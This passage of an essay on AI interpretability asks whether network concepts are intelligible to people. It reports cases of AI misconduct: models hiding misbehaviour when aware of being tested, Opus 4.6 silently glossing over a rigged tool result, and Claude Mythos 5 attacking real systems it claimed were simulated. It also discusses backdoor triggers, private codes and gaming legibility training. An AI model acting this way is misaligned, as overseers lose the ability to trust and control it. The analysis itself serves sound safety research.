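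But mathematicians have begun to work through the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems within two days of the proof's release. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements in classical terms, which it doesn't prove, and works through the simplest case in full. The guide is still a draft, but it shows that at least the outline of the argument can be written in ordinary mathematical language.

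A shortened proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that one too. It is less than half a percent as long as the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary, and their number was not a good measure of how hard the ideas are. The short version is still hard to read, because even a short formal proof may not include the reasons for choosing each step.

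Nothing in the proof can be untranslatable in Davidson's sense, because Alpöge's code builds directly on Mathlib, so every new definition in it ultimately rests on definitions that people wrote. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Readers of the proof are like Edward's child, who knew every concept in the explanation of the checkmate but could not follow it, though unlike the child, they can look for a shorter explanation.

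### When length becomes a barrier

The distinction between concepts that take long to explain and concepts that are alien to people is not very sharp. People cope with long explanations by naming things. Mathematicians can take in a theorem quickly because they have learned its terms one at a time, but they could hardly read a textbook if they had to replace every term with its full definition. New words for machine concepts could help people in the same way.

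This works only if a long concept divides into parts that make sense separately. Rubinstein's 13 statements do, so different people can study different ones and combine what they learn. A rule with ten thousand unrelated conditions could not be learned this way. Even if each condition were clear, no name for a group of them would help anyone grasp the rule, so for human purposes it would be alien. AlphaFold might turn out to rely on rules like this. There is no sign so far that the chess concepts or the Riemann proof do.

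Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim offer adversarial examples as a case that people will never be able to reason about. They may be right, but people can understand things they can't see. They understand ultraviolet light well, for example, because they have instruments to detect it and a short theory to explain it. Whether a short theory could explain adversarial patterns is an open question.

Researchers looking for alien concepts in chess could try teaching grandmasters some of the concepts that the student program failed to learn. If the grandmasters learned these too, a program's failure would be a poor guide to human limits. If they did not, researchers would at least know to search among the concepts the program could not learn.

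## What limits does this set on interpretability?

Interpretability researchers don't need most of the links between a shared world and an intelligible machine to hold. A network's concepts can come from physics or from human writing, as long as people can grasp what the researchers find. The grandmasters' lessons and the guide to the Riemann proof suggest that people sometimes can, but the field as a whole is working on the assumption that they usually can.

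### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turned this bet into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided it falls within some class of explanatory complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak form a precondition of interpretability because the field's purpose is to explain networks to people. If a network relied mostly on alien concepts, better tools would only locate those concepts more precisely. They think a convincing case against the weak form should make researchers consider working on something else.

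Even so, they offer no argument for either form of the conjecture, and they leave any proof or refutation to later work, which would first have to make it precise. They do argue that something inside networks corresponds to the structure of the world. Otherwise it would be a miracle that networks predict new cases so well, just as the success of physics would be a miracle if there were no electrons. But this argument gives no reason to think that people could understand what is inside a network, especially one that predicts better than people do.

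The best case for optimism draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who compares explanation to computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If people are universal in the same way, their slow thinking and poor memories are only practical obstacles, and with enough time, notes and good tools they could understand any explanation that another mind could.

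The weak point of the principle is that nobody has defined the class of explanatory complexity. Computer scientists can state exactly what makes a machine universal, but there is no similar test for explainers. The principle is true by definition if the class includes only minds that people can understand, but it is a bold claim with almost no support if the class includes every possible mind.

The comparison with computers is also of limited help. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in Leela and arrive at the right move, so people are already universal in the computer scientist's sense. But they would have only a record of the arithmetic, which explains almost nothing. An optimist needs to show that every such record has a version short enough to grasp, and universality doesn't guarantee this because it puts no limit on length.

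### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They define a property of a network as any set of its internal states. The states in which a model is about to refuse a request form one such set, and so does any arbitrary collection of states. A description is a finite string of symbols in English, algebra or code.

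Finite strings are countable, which means that one could list them all and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sets of states are not countable if the network has infinitely many states, as it would if activations could take any value on a continuous scale. This follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor's:

$$|\text{descriptions}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Here $\mathbb{N}$ is the set of whole numbers, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of internal states, and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$. So some properties have no finite description.

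Real networks have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A network with $N$ states has $2^N$ properties, and each can be described, if only by listing the states that have it. But most of these descriptions are very long. For example, ten on-off units have 1,024 states and $2^{1024}$ properties, and descriptions of up to 100 bits can pick out fewer than $2^{101}$ of them.

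The argument proves that undescribed properties exist, but Pierucci and colleagues accept that it does not prove that any network uses one. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that no computation depends on. The same proof applies to a thermostat. There are uncountably many sets of temperatures, most of them indescribable, but the thermostat responds only to whether the room is below 20 degrees.

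Any property that a real network computes has a finite description, because the network's weights provide one. For example, the weights leading to a later unit specify the states in which it will switch on. Intelligibility depends on whether there is also a description short enough, and made of familiar enough parts, for a person to use, and counting sets can't show whether there is one.

### Looking only for human concepts

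Pierucci and colleagues make the stronger point that when researchers search with tools that start from human concepts, they will find either a human concept or nothing. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the property. Network Dissection, a method for vision models, compares units with a fixed vocabulary of objects, materials and colours. Persona vectors, which are directions for a model's character traits, start from a description of the trait in ordinary language.

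Pierucci and colleagues compare the result to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of aliens. Networks could represent the world in a vast number of ways, yet almost everything researchers have found inside them looks familiar, possibly because they have mostly looked for familiar things.

Sparse autoencoders reduce this bias because they extract features before anyone names them. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using one still means assuming that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Researchers also tend to judge the extracted features by how easily they can label them, so they would probably mistake a dictionary full of strange but important features for a bad one.

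Features that people could not interpret have not been rare in studies that started without labels and reported such failures. Participants saw no common theme in most of the vision-model dimensions that few models shared, and Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of Leela's features. Both failures could be due to the tools used.

To find better evidence, Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a xeno-representation. Researchers must be able to find the same structure reliably across a range of inputs. Changing it must have specific effects that an equally large random change would not have. Interpretations of it must remain weak or keep changing, even though the structure is stable.

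They report no confirmed case, and their examples, such as a region of activation space where the states for unrelated inputs converge, are hypothetical. The closest research finding so far may be the unexplained effect of the word "lack" on Gemma and Gemini. But "lack" is a word in a request, and the experiments did not locate an internal structure behind its effect.

The third criterion also depends on the methods available at the time, so a structure that meets it in 2026 might have a good label in 2027.

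### Putting activations into words

The weak form of Explanatory Optimism needs a way to measure "most". Two methods published in 2026 partly provide this by testing how much of a language model's activity can be put into words.

The first comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model. The first receives the original model's activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them, less than 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The second sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards a close match, and people can read the description that passes between the copies. The score is

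$$\text{share recovered} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the original set of activations, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average over many texts. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Some of the missing 20–40% may be noise, or detail that doesn't fit into 500 tokens. Some may be due to limited training, since the score was still rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. But some may be information that the model cannot express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

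A description of a model's activations can also score high but miss the important part. Suppose the activations vary equally in 1,000 independent directions, and one of them determines whether the model stops when told to. A description that captured the other 999 would score 0.999 for variance explained but omit the direction a safety researcher most needs to know about.

The descriptions also contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this was only weak evidence of whether any single claim was true.

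Another worry is that the model writing each description and the copy of it reading the description could develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry meanings that people would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information is probably in the words' ordinary meanings.

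Researchers can also use the descriptions to help control the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

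The second method, the Jacobian lens, looks for something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they work out how a small change to the activations at position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They average the result over 1,000 texts:

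$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying activations by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

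Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of a model's activity that a small number of these word-directions can express. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The part that is easiest to put into words therefore seems to matter more than its size suggests, at least for deliberate reasoning.

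The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the results on GPT-2, a much older model.

Both methods measure what a model can put into words, but people may understand things about a model that it can't verbalise. People can't describe how their own brains keep them upright, yet physiologists can explain much of it. Similarly, language models track features such as the length of a line of text, which researchers can read from the activations whether or not the model would mention them. The share of a model's processing that it can't verbalise is therefore a poor estimate of how much is alien to humans.

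### Does interpretability peak at human level?

Even if people can understand most of what today's networks do, they might not be able to understand future ones. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports a conjecture by Olah, an interpretability researcher, about how interpretability changes as models improve.

Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, and Olah suspected that this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and so rely on confused versions of them. Better models have room for the proper concepts. He had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to remain crisp but become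 increasingly alien.

The evidence is mixed on whether models become easier to interpret as they approach human ability and harder to interpret once they surpass it. Many human concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations as it got better at chess, which fits the rise. Even after it far surpassed every human player, people could still recognise some of its concepts and learn others, so any fall in chess is probably not steep. In vision, classifiers became worse at predicting activity in the macaque visual cortex as they reached and passed human accuracy, which fits the fall. But Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions people could most easily name, which were also the ones many models share, were no more common in larger or more accurate models.

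The results from the language autoencoders are equally unclear. The autoencoders recovered a smaller share for Claude Opus 4.6 than for two smaller Claude models, a possible early sign of decline, but their descriptions of Opus were the most informative on four of five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from either result because the three autoencoders had different training budgets.

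None of these studies tests the whole curve. Chess would be a good place to test it, because a single training run takes a network from beginner to superhuman strength and ratings measure its progress. Researchers could extract features at many stages and ask strong players to interpret them without knowing which stage they came from. The test would be harder for language models, which can be far ahead of people in one subject and behind them in another. Their interpretability might peak at a different time in each subject.

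Hubinger suggests that the fall in interpretability might occur only if people interpret models unaided. With AI assistance, interpretability might level off or keep rising. This is close to Deutsch's view, with the assistant as one of the tools. People would then have to trust the assistant's account of concepts they could not check for themselves.

### Finding legible concepts and training for them

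If models drift away from human concepts, developers could try to correct this by rewarding legible concepts during training. Olah compared this to teachers asking students to show their work. Feedback on how a model reaches its answers might teach it to be right for the right reasons.

Olah and his co-authors had already noted the danger that training could change how a model looks through an interpretability tool without changing how it thinks. The tool would then no longer provide independent evidence. How likely this is depends on how good human concepts are for the task. If they are already close to the best available, a little training toward them may be enough. If stranger concepts work better, training for performance will conflict with training for legibility, and a model might look readable while running a computation that nobody can follow.

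Legibility also tends to decline when training rewards something else. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which AI agents first communicated in human language, then trained on a task whose reward had nothing to do with language. Their messages remained useful to one another but drifted from human language. Similarly, in some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, where the model had not first learned to write summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

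Gurnee and colleagues tried to shape what a model thinks by training what it would say. They trained it to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train it to behave differently. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement, which suggests they helped cause it. However, the researchers checked this result with the same lens that had inspired the training, so confirmation from an unrelated method would be more convincing.

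It is also unclear how far such training would generalize. A model might use human concepts in situations like those it trained on and other concepts elsewhere. Looking for concepts humans can understand in an already trained model avoids this problem, but only if the model has enough of them.

### What broad categories are good for

How much understanding people need depends on what they want to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at some level of precision. A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a very precise one.

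This matters because much of the evidence for shared concepts concerns broad categories. One such category, a model's awareness that it is being tested, has already proved useful. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at the company responded by steering the model against this awareness. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations of this kind can bring out harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden.

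Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, their descriptions showed signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. They warn that these figures don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. But comparing evaluations is still useful because it shows which ones need to be more realistic.

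Broad themes can also lead researchers to the cause of a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. Well before the answer began, the descriptions of its activations repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which the requests had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. False details in the descriptions did little harm here because the team could check the training data.

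Other questions depend on finer distinctions. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on exact timing and shades of meaning, which are much harder to get right than the general theme.

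Pierucci and colleagues discuss a more serious case, in which Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in a simulation, but a configuration error gave it access to real systems. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, despite substantial evidence that it was not, and making the truth clearer did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic later cautioned against inferring what the model believed from what it had written. Finding that the concept of a simulation was active would not have been enough either. Chalmers's distinction between concepts and attitudes implies that researchers would also need to know whether the model believed it was in a simulation, merely assumed it was, or was using the claim as an excuse.

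Guarantees are harder still, because they have to cover rare triggers and untested situations. A category that fits 99% of cases can't support a guarantee if the dangerous behaviour is in the other 1%.

Pierucci and colleagues propose that safety work should rely partly on methods that need no translation, such as monitoring structures that researchers have located but can't interpret. This should work for structures with known effects, since an alarm can respond to a feature that nobody has interpreted. But somebody has to decide which features should set off the alarm, and without an interpretation they can judge a feature only by the effects they have already seen.
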